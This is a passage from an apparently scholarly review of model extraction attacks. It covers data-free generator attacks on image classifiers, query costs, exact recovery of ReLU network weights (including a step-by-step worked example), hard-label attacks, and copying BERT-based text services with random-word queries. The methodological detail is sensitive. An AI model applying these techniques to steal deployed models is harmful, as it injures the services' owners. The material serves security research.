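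A single direction can be enough, even though it gives an extremely poor estimate of the gradient. A random direction in 3,072 dimensions is nearly at right angles to the true gradient, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.014 (1 would be a perfect match). But the nudge still shows whether the disagreement rises or falls along that line, so the generator at least moves the right way. When *Data-Free Model Extraction* tested reversing the estimate at random half the time, the copy never passed 20% accuracy. With the correct sign and one direction (m = 1), the copy reached 85% on CIFAR-10 after 10 million queries, while m = 10 needed 20 million. Kariyappa and colleagues, by contrast, found that using fewer than ten directions gave worse results on CIFAR-10. The two attacks used different losses, which may explain the conflict.

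### Results on house numbers and small photographs

| Target | Attack | Queries | Target's accuracy | Copy's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 95.25% | 94.32% |
| SVHN | *Data-Free Model Extraction* | 2 million | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | Kariyappa and colleagues | 30 million | 92.26% | 89.85% |
| CIFAR-10 | *Data-Free Model Extraction* | 20 million | 95.5% | 88.1% |
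| CIFAR-10 | *Data-Free Model Extraction* | 30 million | 95.5% | 89.9% |

Both attacks produced good copies without using any real images. The SVHN result is less impressive than it looks because random noise already works well on that task, but on CIFAR-10 nearly all of the copy's performance came from the generator.

The *MAZE* figures have not had a clean independent check. *Data-Free Model Extraction* reports an attempt to reproduce the attack from its description, after Kariyappa and colleagues declined to share their code. The attempt reached 45.6% on CIFAR-10 and 91.1% on SVHN. It used smaller query budgets and different target networks, so it does not refute the original numbers, but it suggests that the attack is delicate. *Data-Free Model Extraction* acknowledges that its own method's accuracy can also depend heavily on the training settings, and that its reported budgets leave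 out the queries spent on finding good ones.

Related photographs could work better than a generator. *Data-Free Model Extraction* also copied its CIFAR-10 target by sending pictures from CIFAR-100, and this copy reached 93.5% accuracy, higher than any copy made with the generator. Pictures of house numbers gave at most 66.6%, and handwritten digits 37.2%. The generator is therefore useful mainly to an attacker who has no images similar to the target's inputs. With only 100 of the target's own training images, an extended version of *MAZE* reached 97% to 100% of the target's accuracy and needed 2 to 24 times fewer queries than the original.

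### What the queries would cost

Chandrasekaran and colleagues list Amazon's price as $0.10 per 1,000 individual queries. Image services typically charged $1 or more for the same number. The next table applies both prices to published query budgets. The Knockoff Nets row comes from the tests in *MAZE*, which used the 50,000 CIFAR-100 training images.

| Attack | Target | Queries | Copy's accuracy as a share of the target's | At $0.10 per 1,000 | At $1 per 1,000 |
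|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | Flowers | 2,550 | 97% | $0.26 | $2.55 |
| Knockoff Nets | CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 89% | $5 | $50 |
| *Data-Free Model Extraction* | SVHN | 2 million | 99% | $200 | $2,000 |
| *Data-Free Model Extraction* | CIFAR-10 | 20 million | 92% | $2,000 | $20,000 |
| Kariyappa and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 30 million | 97% | $3,000 | $30,000 |

Against the same CIFAR-10 target, *MAZE* used 600 times as many queries as Knockoff Nets and gained about seven points of accuracy. On traffic signs it did slightly worse, with 88.31% against 89.86%. The attack would also be slow, since 20 million queries would take more than three weeks at the speed Correia-Silva and colleagues achieved with Microsoft's service. The attacker can't send them all at once, because the generator needs the answers from each round to make the next images.

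I don't think this is a practical threat to a paid image service, because $20,000 would buy only a classifier that sorts thumbnails into ten classes.

With $50 and a set of related photographs, the same buyer could have made a copy nearly as good. The attack makes more sense where no related images exist, as with rare medical data, but neither paper tested such a task.

Larger images would make the attack harder still. Kariyappa and colleagues observed that the number of queries seems to grow with the size of the input and the difficulty of the task, and neither paper tested images larger than 32 by 32 pixels. Each 224 by 224 pixel colour image in *CloudLeak* contains 150,528 numbers, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. For an image of that size, a single random direction would have an average cosine similarity of only about 0.002 with the true gradient.

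The price of queries matters much less when the target runs on a phone or camera that the attacker owns, because nobody charges for them. *Data-Free Model Extraction* mentions this exception, and *DivQAT*, a 2025 paper on protecting compressed models for such devices, treats generator attacks as a threat to them. But *DivQAT*'s review of earlier attacks ranks Knockoff Nets above the other leading methods, despite its simplicity. Researchers have also kept trying to reduce the number of queries. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) cites several such attempts, including QUDA, a version of the generator attack for limited query budgets.

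## Accurate copies and exact copies of neural networks, 2019 to 2026

Jagielski and colleagues studied how closely a copy can match its target. They first trained copies on the target's answers, then calculated the target's weights directly.

"High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks" sorts attacks by goal. A thief needs a copy that is accurate at the task, while someone preparing a further attack needs fidelity, which means the copy agrees with the target on a particular kind of input. Finding out whether a person's record was in the training data requires agreement on unaltered records, including unusual ones, and making adversarial examples requires it on slightly altered inputs. The strictest realistic goal is functional equivalence, where the copy gives the same output as the target on every possible input. An attacker can use such a copy to examine what the target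 has learned internally, including traits of the input that are unrelated to the target's task.

A functionally equivalent copy may still have different parameters from the original. In the networks that Jagielski and colleagues studied, doubling every weight into a node and halving every weight out of it leaves the outputs unchanged, as does swapping two nodes in the same layer, so an attacker can't distinguish such networks by querying them. The cleverhans blog post about this research, *In Model Extraction, Don’t Just Ask ‘How?’* (2020), argues that an attacker has to settle details such as the goal before choosing a method.

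### Networks that resist exact copying

Some networks are practically impossible to copy exactly. Jagielski and colleagues describe a small one that returns zero unless the input falls inside one tiny box, where each of k features is within a particular narrow range. The network uses three nodes to check each feature. If each feature can take p values, the box could be in any of p^k places, and a query that returns zero rules out only one. With ten pixels and 256 brightness levels, the worst case is 256¹⁰ queries, or about 10²⁴. Missing the box would not matter to a thief, because a copy that always returned zero would be right on practically every input.

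An attacker can't always check whether a finished copy is exact. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard, even for someone who can read all the weights of both. Their proof uses a network that gives a non-zero output only if some of the numbers in a list add up to a chosen total. Deciding whether it is equivalent to a network that always returns zero means deciding whether such numbers exist, and nobody knows a method for this that is always fast.

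The researchers also cite a theorem that learning a deep network with random weights takes a number of examples that grows exponentially with the number of layers, if the learning method relies on averages over many examples, as gradient descent does. Trained networks are not random, so the theorem does not rule out good copies made by training. But it gave the researchers a reason to look for a method that uses individual answers instead of averages.

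### Copying a network trained on a billion photographs

Training a copy worked, as measured by task accuracy, even when the target was far larger than the attacker's dataset. The target was an image classifier with 193 million parameters, which its developers had trained on a billion Instagram photographs. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the classifier's first choice was correct for 84.2% of test images, and its top five choices included the correct answer for 97.2%.

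The attacker had ImageNet's 1.3 million training photographs and ignored their labels. Jagielski and colleagues trained copies on the target's probabilities for either a tenth of the photographs or all of them. For comparison, they trained the same networks on the true labels without querying the target. They also tried semi-supervised learning, which combines labelled and unlabelled examples. They rotated each photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and trained the network to recognise the rotation, which needs no labels from the target. The table shows how often the correct class was among the network's top five.

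| Copy's network | Labelled images | True labels | Target's answers | True labels and rotation | Target's answers and rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 130,000 | 81.86% | 82.71% | 82.27% | 82.76% |
| ResNet-200 | 130,000 | 83.50% | 84.81% | 85.10% | 86.17% |
| ResNet-50 | 1.3 million | 92.45% | 93.00% | – | – |
| ResNet-200 | 1.3 million | 93.70% | 94.26% | – | – |

Using the target's answers instead of the true labels helped in every case, but only by 0.5 to 1.3 points. For ResNet-200 with 130,000 labelled images, keeping the true labels and adding the rotation task helped more. At $1 per 1,000 queries, labelling all 1.3 million photographs would cost $1,300 and gain about half a point over labels that anyone can download. An attacker with unlabelled photographs would gain much more from the same spending.

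Semi-supervised learning reduced the number of queries far more on smaller images. Jagielski and colleagues used MixMatch, a method that also trains the copy on its own predictions for unlabelled images. The models they copied were 97.36% accurate on house numbers (SVHN) and 95.75% accurate on CIFAR-10.

| Target | Training method | 250 queries | 1,000 queries | 4,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
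| SVHN | Queried images only | 79.25% | 89.47% | 94.25% |
| SVHN | MixMatch | 95.82% | 96.87% | 97.07% |
| CIFAR-10 | Queried images only | 53.35% | 73.47% | 86.51% |
| CIFAR-10 | MixMatch | 87.98% | 90.63% | 93.29% |

With 250 queries, the MixMatch attack produced a CIFAR-10 copy about as accurate as the one that *Data-Free Model Extraction* made with 20 million. However, the MixMatch attacker had all 50,000 of the target's training images, without labels, and could have labeled 250 of them by hand instead of querying the target.

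### Training noise and the limits of agreement

Training is less suitable for exact copying because it is partly random. A network starts with random parameters and processes its examples in a random order. Even if the attacker fixes both, calculations on a graphics processor can vary slightly between runs.

Jagielski and colleagues measured the effect on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, using networks that were about 90% accurate. Their attacker knew the target's exact training data and settings. They repeated each training run ten times and measured agreement on three kinds of input.

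| Test inputs | Same start and order | Same order only | Same start only | Both different |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 93.7% | 93.2% | 93.1% | 93.4% |
| Adversarial examples | 73.6% | 65.4% | 65.3% | 67.1% |
| Random inputs | 65.7% | 60.2% | 59.0% | 60.2% |

Knowing only the starting parameters or only the order did not help, and knowing both raised agreement on ordinary images by only 0.3 points. The models disagreed with the target mainly on unusual images. When images were ranked by the best measures of how typical they were of their class, nearly all of the 90 trained models gave the same answer as the target on the more typical half.

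*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites 93.4% as the maximum agreement in this experiment, but that is not a general limit. Jagielski and colleagues' own MixMatch copies agreed with the SVHN target on 97.61% of test images. In a separate preliminary test on Fashion-MNIST, their copies reached 95% agreement with ordinary training and 96.5% when they also learned from the target's gradients. Agreement depends on the task and the training method, though none of these copies agreed fully with its target.

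### Reading weights from the kinks

To make a closer copy, Jagielski and colleagues calculated the weights, much as Tramèr and colleagues had done for logistic regression. Their method works on networks whose nodes, or neurons, use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common function defined as ReLU(t) = max(t, 0). Each neuron adds a bias to the weighted sum of its inputs, then passes on the result if it is positive and zero if it is not. The network's output is therefore made of flat pieces that meet wherever a neuron switches on or off.

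Suppose the target is a single neuron, f(x) = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1). An attacker who doesn't know the two weights and the bias can find them as follows.

1. Query (0, 0), which returns 0, and (1, 0), which returns 1.
2. Measure the slope at each point by raising one input at a time by 0.001. Near (0, 0) the output stays at 0, so the gradient is (0, 0). Near (1, 0) the output rises to 1.002 and 1.001, so the gradient is (2, 1).
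3. Subtract the gradients. The jump from (0, 0) to (2, 1) gives the weights.
4. Extend the two straight pieces along the x₁ axis. One stays at 0 and the other follows 1 + 2(x₁ − 1), so they meet at x₁ = 0.5. A query at (0.5, 0) returns 0, as expected if there is only one kink in between.
5. At the kink, the neuron's sum is zero. Since 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0 = 1, the bias must be −1.

In a network with one hidden layer, the other neurons contribute the same slope on both sides of the kink, so the subtraction removes them. If the next layer multiplies this neuron's output by 3, the jump in slope is (6, 3). The attacker can't separate the 3 from the weights but doesn't need to, because the network behaves identically if the neuron has weights of 6 and 3 and a bias of −3 and the next layer multiplies its output by 1.

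The attacker cannot tell from the jump which side of the kink the neuron is active on. Since ReLU(t) − ReLU(−t) = t, replacing a neuron with its mirror image changes the output by a linear function, which other parts of the network could account for. To find the sign, the attacker starts at an input where the neuron's sum is zero and changes the input so that only this sum moves, first up and then down. The output changes only when the move switches the neuron on. This method works when the network has fewer hidden neurons than inputs.

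The gradient method comes from Milli, Schmidt and colleagues (2018), in *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations*. They studied services that explain a decision by showing how strongly each part of the input affects it, which can reveal the gradient. For a linear model, one gradient contains all the weights. For a network with h hidden neurons and no biases, they proved that on the order of h log h gradient queries are enough, regardless of the number of inputs. Estimating gradients from ordinary outputs multiplies the number of queries by the number of inputs, which is 784 for a handwritten digit. The proof requires that no neuron's weights are a combination of the others'.

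Jagielski and colleagues made the attack work with ordinary queries, as long as the target returned its raw scores as 64-bit numbers, which hold about 16 significant digits. They copied digit classifiers with one hidden layer. Copying a classifier with 12,500 parameters took about 150,000 queries, and the copy agreed with its target on all 10,000 test images. Copying one with 100,000 parameters took 1.2 million queries, and the copy disagreed with its target on two images.

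The remaining errors came from about one gradient estimate in 10,000. A wrong weight produces a wrong bias, which affects every input. Jagielski and colleagues reduced the effect by keeping the recovered first layer, training a small correction to its biases and then training the final layer. In the worst case, this raised agreement from 80% to 99.75%. With the correction, their copy of a digit classifier with 400,000 parameters reached 99.31% agreement, using 4.8 million queries.

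Every adversarial example made with the corrected copies also fooled the target. These examples changed each pixel by at most 0.1, a third of what Papernot and colleagues had mostly allowed for digits. The attack worked just as well on CIFAR-10 networks of the same size, but those networks were only 29.2% to 45.9% accurate, because a single fully connected hidden layer is poorly suited to classifying photographs.

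### Boundaries that bend

If a network has more than one hidden layer, an attacker who finds a kink does not know which layer caused it. Rolnick and Körding (2019), in *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, showed that the attacker can work this out from the shape of the boundaries. A first-layer neuron switches on or off along a straight line, or along a flat surface when there are more than two inputs. The boundary of a deeper neuron bends exactly where it crosses the boundary of a neuron in an earlier layer.

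For example, suppose the first layer computes a = ReLU(2x₁ + x₂ − 1) and b = ReLU(x₂), and a neuron in the second layer switches on when a + b > 2. To the left of x₁ = −0.5, the neuron's boundary is the horizontal line x₂ = 2, because a is off there. At (−0.5, 2), a switches on and the boundary turns downwards along x₂ = 1.5 − x₁. The attacker can work out from the angle of the turn that the second-layer neuron gives a and b equal weight.

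Rolnick and Körding find kinks in the network's output along random lines, fit a flat surface to each, and check whether the network still has a kink far away on the same surface. If it does, the neuron causing the kink is in the first layer. They then follow the bent boundaries to recover later layers. They prove that, for almost all fully connected networks in which the boundaries of connected neurons cross, this reveals the number of layers, their sizes and all the weights, apart from reordering and rescaling. In experiments, they recover only the first layer of networks with two, three and four layers, and most of the second layer of two-layer networks. If the boundaries of two connected neurons never cross, the method cannot find the weight between them.

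### Codebreaking methods

In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov compare the attack to breaking a cipher. A cryptanalyst chooses messages, sees them encrypted and tries to work out the secret key, which corresponds to the network's weights. Cryptographers took decades to design ciphers that withstand such attacks, but neural networks are not designed to withstand them.

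Carlini and colleagues remove one layer at a time. They collect kinks without knowing which layer each comes from, then calculate a set of weights from each as if it came from the first layer. Kinks from the same first-layer neuron give matching weights, while those from deeper neurons give inconsistent results, so the attacker keeps the weights that appear more than once. In later layers, a neuron's inputs are other neurons' outputs, so the attacker can't set them directly. Because about half of those outputs are zero, each kink reveals only some of the neuron's weights, and the attacker merges partial lists that overlap.

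Small errors grow from layer to layer. An error of about one in a million in the first layer became one in ten thousand in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. Carlini and colleagues therefore used the recovered layers to predict where further kinks should be, searched for their true positions and corrected the weights. This roughly doubled the number of accurate digits.

The table gives the number of inputs, the neurons in each hidden layer and the single output. The error is the largest difference between the copy's output and the target's, over inputs between 0 and 1.

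| Network | Parameters | Earlier attack: queries | Earlier attack: error | Carlini and colleagues: queries | Carlini and colleagues: error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 784-32-1 | 25,120 | 301,000 | 23 | 602,000 | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 784-128-1 | 100,480 | 1.2 million | 34 | 3.0 million | 4 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 10-10-10-1 | 210 | 4.2 million | 0.09 | 66,000 | 4 × 10⁻¹² |
| 10-20-20-1 | 420 | 34 million | failed | 140,000 | 2 × 10⁻¹² |
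| 40-20-10-10-1 | 1,110 | – | – | 228,000 | 9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 80-40-20-1 | 4,020 | – | – | 371,000 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

The earlier attack on the first two networks was by Jagielski and colleagues, and the one on the next two was by Rolnick and Körding. The new attack needed far fewer queries on the deeper networks, but two to two and a half times as many on those with one hidden layer. The errors of 23 and 34 also show that a copy can agree with its target on nearly every test image and still be badly wrong on some inputs.

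Signs were the main obstacle to attacking larger networks. When a hidden layer has more neurons than the network has inputs, the attack by Carlini and colleagues has to try every combination of the neurons' signs for that layer. Twenty neurons have about a million combinations, while 128 have about 3 × 10³⁸. Testing them requires no extra queries, but no computer could finish the search for 128 neurons. Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues later removed the exhaustive search in *Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models*. Polynomial time means the work grows as a fixed power of the network's size instead of doubling with each added neuron.

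### Exact recovery from class labels

The early attacks needed precise numerical outputs, and Jagielski and colleagues wrote that returning only class labels would defeat theirs. In 2024, a team that included Carlini published an attack that needs only labels. It uses bends in the boundary between two classes, which occur where a hidden neuron switches, as they do in a deeper neuron's boundary. If a classifier flags an input when a + b − 2 is above zero, the bent line in the earlier example is the class boundary, and the attacker can trace it with a halving search like Lowd and Meek's. The bend at (−0.5, 2) is then a point on the first neuron's boundary.

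Ito, Miura and Todo (2025) argue in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* that the hard-label attack does not always run in polynomial time. A neuron that is almost always active rarely bends the decision boundary, so the attacker lacks the bend needed to recover its weights. One such neuron can stop the attack, and ignoring it leaves a significant error. Ito and colleagues show that finding an input that switches the neuron off, which would reveal the bend, becomes exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. They propose cross-layer extraction to get around the problem.

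*Normal Alignment* (2026) claims to recover all the signs exactly from labels in polynomial time. This does not settle the dispute over the whole attack, because Ito and colleagues' objection concerns neurons whose weights the attacker may be unable to recover.

### How far deployed models are from these networks

Deployed models are much larger than the networks that Jagielski and colleagues trained for direct recovery. The largest of those had about 1.6 million parameters, less than a hundredth as many as the classifier they had copied by training. Their direct recovery attack used about 12 queries per parameter. At that rate, recovering the classifier would take 2.3 billion queries and cost $2.3 million at $1 per 1,000 queries, while training a useful but inexact copy would take about $130 worth of queries.

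Numerical precision is another obstacle. Carlini and colleagues assumed 64-bit arithmetic and complete outputs, while many deployed networks calculate with 16-bit numbers, which hold only about three significant digits. The attacker must also make tiny changes to the input. If a service accepts ordinary image files with 256 brightness levels, the smallest change to a pixel is about 0.004 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a large network may have many kinks within that distance. Rolnick and Körding acknowledge that adding noise to the outputs defeats their method. *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) cites a paper that describes output rounding in its title as "not a free defense", so coarser outputs may not stop attackers.

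Many deployed networks also have a different architecture. Convolutional layers use the same weights at every position in an image, but Rolnick and Körding's method treats each position as a separate neuron, which makes the calculation enormous. Pooling layers, which combine neighbouring values, add kinks that the method can't handle. Carlini and colleagues thought they could remove most of their assumptions, but not the requirement that every neuron use ReLU or another function made of straight pieces. Large language models generally use smooth functions, and researchers have exactly recovered only the output layer of some commercial models.

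Researchers are now trying to relax these restrictions. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Networks Without Known Architecture Assumption* (2026) addresses attackers who do not know the network's design in advance, and *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting* (2026) does the same for convolutional networks. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) cites attacks, some from 2026, on networks with max pooling and with various activation functions.

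## Copying BERT-based text services, 2019 to 2021

Direct recovery of weights worked only on small networks, so anyone who wanted to copy a text service in 2019 had to train a copy on its answers. Text looked harder to attack this way than images. Many attacks on image classifiers move an input slightly towards the decision boundary, for instance by brightening some pixels. Text can't be changed this gradually, because a word can only be replaced by another word. Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019), in *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, tried a similar method that swaps whole words, with limited success.

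Some text services also have more complicated inputs and outputs. A question-answering service may take a paragraph and a question, and return the part of the paragraph that answers the question. A 100-word paragraph contains 5,050 possible answers, counting every unbroken run of words. Krishna and colleagues knew of only one earlier attack on text models, in which Pal and colleagues copied small classifiers that took a single text as input.

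### A public starting point

By 2019, many text services were built from the same public model, BERT, which Google released in 2018. BERT turns each word of a text into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it. It was trained to do this by predicting hidden words in a large body of unlabelled text. To build a sentiment classifier, a developer adds a small output layer and fine-tunes the whole network on labelled examples.

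An attacker can download BERT too, so the copy and the target can start from the same parameters, apart from the output layer. Krishna and colleagues suspected that this would make copying easier. They tested the idea on BERT-large, a version with 24 layers, which they had fine-tuned for four tasks:

- SST2 asks whether a sentence from a film review is favourable.
- MNLI gives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and asks whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither.
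- SQuAD gives a paragraph and a question, and the answer is a run of words from the paragraph.
- BoolQ gives a paragraph and a question with a yes-or-no answer.

### Queries made of random words

The attacker had no training data for any of these tasks. Krishna and colleagues made queries from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, in two ways. One generator strung together randomly drawn words to match the length of a real sentence or paragraph. The other used real sentences and paragraphs, though for SST2 and MNLI it replaced rare words with random common ones.

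One random query to the sentiment classifier was "cent 1977, preparation (120 remote Program finance add broader protection". The target labelled it negative with a probability of 76.54%.

Tasks with two inputs needed an extra rule to connect the inputs. For MNLI, the attacker copied the premise and replaced three words to make the hypothesis. For example, "Mike zone fights Woods Second State known, defined come" became "Mike zone released, Woods Second HMS males defined come", and the target model labeled the pair a contradiction with 99.89% confidence. For SQuAD, the attacker drew 5 to 15 words from the paragraph, put a word such as "What" or "Where" in front and added a question mark.

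These rules made a large difference. When the attacker paired unrelated Wikipedia sentences, the MNLI copy was 52.03% accurate, because the target almost always labeled the pairs "neutral" or "contradiction". When the attacker shuffled the premise to make the hypothesis, the copy reached 56.11%, because the target usually classified the second sentence as following from the first. Replacing three words of the premise instead gave about 76%. On SQuAD, leaving out the opening question word and the question mark lowered the score of the random-word copy from 79.1 to 71.0. This attacker has to understand the task, unlike the attacker in Knockoff Nets, who did not know what the target's outputs meant.

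The table shows the main results. Except in the last row, the attacker sent as many queries as there were examples in the target's training set. SQuAD scores are F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words. If the right answer is "Ottoman forces" and the model returns "Ottoman", the F1 is 67 out of 100, because the one word it returned is right but is only half the answer.

| Task | Queries | Cost | Target's score | Copy, random words | Copy, Wikipedia text | Agreement, Wikipedia text |
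|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | 67,349 | $62.35 | 93.1% | 90.1% | 91.4% | 94.9% |
| MNLI | 392,702 | $387.82 | 85.8% | 76.3% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| SQuAD | 87,599 | $115.01 | 90.6 | 79.1 | 86.1 | 86.6 |
| BoolQ | 9,427 | $5.42 | 76.1% | failed | 66.8% | 72.5% |
| BoolQ | 471,350 | $516.05 | 76.1% | – | 72.7% | 84.7% |

Krishna and colleagues estimated the costs from Google's prices for sentiment and entity analysis, because Google sold no service for inference or question answering. An attacker might pay less, because several providers gave each account some free queries and one person could open many accounts.

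The SQuAD copy reached 95% of its target's score even though its training data contained no sensible questions. The first BoolQ copy scored 66.8%, only 4.7 points above the 62.1% it would have scored by always giving the more common answer. With 50 times as many queries, the copy achieved about three quarters of the target's improvement over that baseline. Krishna and colleagues suspected that a yes or no gives the copy too little information about such a complex task, or that the target was too inaccurate to learn from. SQuAD's longer answers may therefore have helped the attacker, since each is one of thousands of possible runs of words.

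Hiding the probabilities gave almost no protection. When trained only on predicted labels, the Wikipedia copies scored 91.3% on SST2, 77.1% on MNLI and 66.0% on BoolQ, each less than a point below the copies trained on probabilities. Atli and colleagues' copy of a bird classifier had lost 37 points without probabilities, but it had to learn 200 classes, whereas these tasks have two or three.

The SQuAD copies agreed with the target much less on new queries from their training-data generators than on real questions. The F1 scores for agreement on these generated queries were 59.2 for Wikipedia text and 50.5 for random words.

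### Smaller budgets, and the value of a real example

Krishna and colleagues also varied the number of queries and trained their target models on smaller samples of the real data. The next table compares the results, with amounts of data as multiples of the original training set.

| Task | Training data | 0.1× | 0.5× | 1× | 10× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 | Real sentences, true labels | 90.4% | 92.5% | 93.1% | – |
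| SST2 | Random words, target's answers | 75.9% | 89.0% | 90.1% | 90.1% |
| SST2 | Wikipedia text, target's answers | 89.6% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 91.4% |
| MNLI | Real pairs, true labels | 81.9% | 85.1% | 85.8% | – |
| MNLI | Random words, target's answers | 59.1% | 75.7% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| MNLI | Wikipedia text, target's answers | 68.0% | 75.9% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| SQuAD | Real questions, true answers | 84.1 | 89.0 | 90.6 | – |
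| SQuAD | Random words, target's answers | 60.6 | 75.8 | 79.1 | 85.8 |
| SQuAD | Wikipedia text, target's answers | 72.4 | 83.8 | 86.1 | 89.4 |

In the sentiment task, about 6,700 Wikipedia sentences, a tenth of the full number of queries, cost around $6 and produced a copy with 89.6% accuracy, close to the best result. Sending more than half the full number did not improve accuracy further.

Made-up queries were much less useful on the other tasks. For SQuAD, training on about 44,000 of them worked slightly less well than training on 8,800 real questions with true answers. For MNLI, training on 39,000 real pairs worked better than training on 3.9 million queries, which would have cost about $3,900 at the same prices. An attacker who could get a modest number of labelled pairs would have done better to train on those than to query the target.

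### Which queries were most useful

To find out which nonsense queries were most useful, Krishna and colleagues trained the SQuAD target five times on the same data, changing only the random seed. The five models gave similar answers to real test questions, with an average agreement of 90.4 F1. Agreement fell to 53.0 on Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words, so the answers to many nonsense queries depended on the random seed.

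The researchers then sorted the queries by how well the five models agreed on them. Copies trained on the queries with the highest agreement scored well above copies trained on the same number of random queries, especially when that number was small. Krishna and Papernot (2020) point out in *How to steal modern NLP systems with gibberish?* that an ordinary attacker can't choose queries this way. The method requires several versions of the target and answers to a large pool of queries before the selection begins.

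Even high-agreement queries made little sense to people. Three volunteers answered 20 queries of each kind on which all five models agreed. They matched the models' answer exactly on 23% of the Wikipedia queries and 22% of the random ones, compared with 77% for the correct answers to real questions. They had mostly picked names that appeared in the paragraph near words from the question, which suggests that the models also relied partly on word overlap.

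Random words were still far better queries than random pixels had been for deep image classifiers. One likely reason is that a single word has meaning, while a single pixel does not. Krishna and Papernot suggest that the image equivalent of a random sentence would be a collage of small patches from real photographs, which might work better than noise.

### What came from the target and what came from BERT

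BERT can't do any of these tasks when an attacker downloads it, because its new output layer starts with random numbers. The copy must learn the task from the target's answers and the attacker's rules for making queries. To answer a real question, it also needs to process English, an ability it gets from BERT rather than from the target's answers to nonsense queries.

To test how much pretraining mattered, Krishna and colleagues copied the SQuAD target with QANet, a question-answering network of 1.3 million parameters that had not been pretrained. In one version, they gave it GloVe, a public list that represents each word by the same numbers in every sentence.

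| Training data | BERT-large | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real questions, true answers | 90.6 | 79.6 | 70.6 |
| Wikipedia text, target's answers | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random words, target's answers | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

QANet did reasonably well with real questions, so its design was adequate for the task. When Wikipedia queries replaced them, its score fell by 17 to 21 points, while BERT's fell by less than five. The networks differ in size and design as well as in pretraining, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of pretraining. A BERT network with random starting parameters would have been a better test.

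A stronger pretrained model also made a better copy. XLNet, a later model that outperformed BERT on many tasks, scored 89.2 after training on the BERT target's answers to Wikipedia queries. That was three points more than a BERT copy and 1.4 less than the target. Starting from the same pretrained model as the target also helped, though less. A 12-layer BERT-base copy reached 75.7% on MNLI when the target was BERT-base and 72.5% when it was BERT-large, even though BERT-large is normally the better model.

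*Beyond Labeling Oracles* questions how much an attacker can learn from inputs unlike the target's usual ones. It estimates that a random input has a 0.01% chance of resembling the normal inputs of an MNLI model, and a 0.00001% chance for a CIFAR-10 model. If the first figure holds for Krishna and colleagues' queries, only about 40 of their 392,702 would have looked normal to the target. The copy must then have learned mainly from abnormal inputs, which helps only if the target treats them roughly as it treats real sentences. But a classifier could follow one boundary on normal inputs and a different one everywhere else, and an attacker who didn't know which inputs were normal would have to learn both.

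An attacker who has real sentences can use the target as a source of cheap labels. *Beyond Labeling Oracles* gives Amazon's price for labelling an image by hand as $0.04. At that price, labels for a tenth of the SST2 sentences would cost about $270, while the same number of queries costs about $6. Film reviews are also easy to find, so querying with random words is of more experimental than practical interest for this task.

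### Reviews, news and typing errors

He, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, used real texts as queries. Their targets were four BERT models, each fine-tuned for a different classification task. One classified American Trustpilot reviews by sentiment, and another did the same for Yelp reviews. The third sorted news stories (AG News) into four topics, and the fourth sorted blog posts into ten. The attacker sent Amazon reviews or news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, and received a probability for each class. The table shows accuracy, with query budgets again given as multiples of the size of the target's training set.

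| Queries | Trustpilot | Yelp | AG News | Blog posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the target itself) | 85.5% | 95.6% | 94.5% | 97.1% |
| Target's own training texts | 86.5% | 95.7% | 94.5% | 96.8% |
| Amazon reviews, 0.1× | 80.0% | 92.4% | 86.6% | 36.8% |
| Amazon reviews, 1× | 85.3% | 94.1% | 88.6% | 88.2% |
| Amazon reviews, 5× | 85.8% | 95.0% | 91.3% | 92.8% |
| News articles, 0.1× | 79.2% | 88.2% | 89.1% | 18.0% |
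| News articles, 1× | 84.2% | 91.1% | 90.5% | 83.1% |
| News articles, 5× | 85.5% | 93.1% | 92.3% | 87.6% |

Queries taken from reviews worked better for copying the review classifiers, as news did for the news classifier, but the difference was at most about three points once the attacker sent a full set of queries. The copy of the blog classifier failed at the smallest budget, which was a tenth of the training set's size. Blog posts resembled neither reviews nor news, but the blog classifier also had the smallest training set, so this budget was only about 710 queries for ten topics. For AG News, it was more than 11,000 queries for four topics. At Google's prices, the 1× budgets would have cost between $7.10 for the blogs and $520 for Yelp.

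He and colleagues then used the copies to make adversarial examples. They found the words that most affected a copy's answer from its gradients, and misspelled them as a person might, such as typing "agg" for "egg". With copies made at the 1× query budget, the target misclassified 35.5% of these examples on Yelp, 47.5% on AG News, 48.6% on Trustpilot and 64.9% on blog posts. Five times as many queries raised the rates by 6 to 12 percentage points on every task except Trustpilot, where the copy's accuracy had hardly improved either.

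These rates are higher than those of three older methods that make adversarial text without gradients, in the best case more than twice as high. He and colleagues conclude that copying a model makes it much easier to fool. However, the older methods' success also varied with the number of queries used to make the copy, so they too seem to have run on the copy. If so, the comparison shows the benefit of using gradients rather than of copying. The paper also doesn't test typing errors in randomly chosen words, which might fool the target fairly often too.

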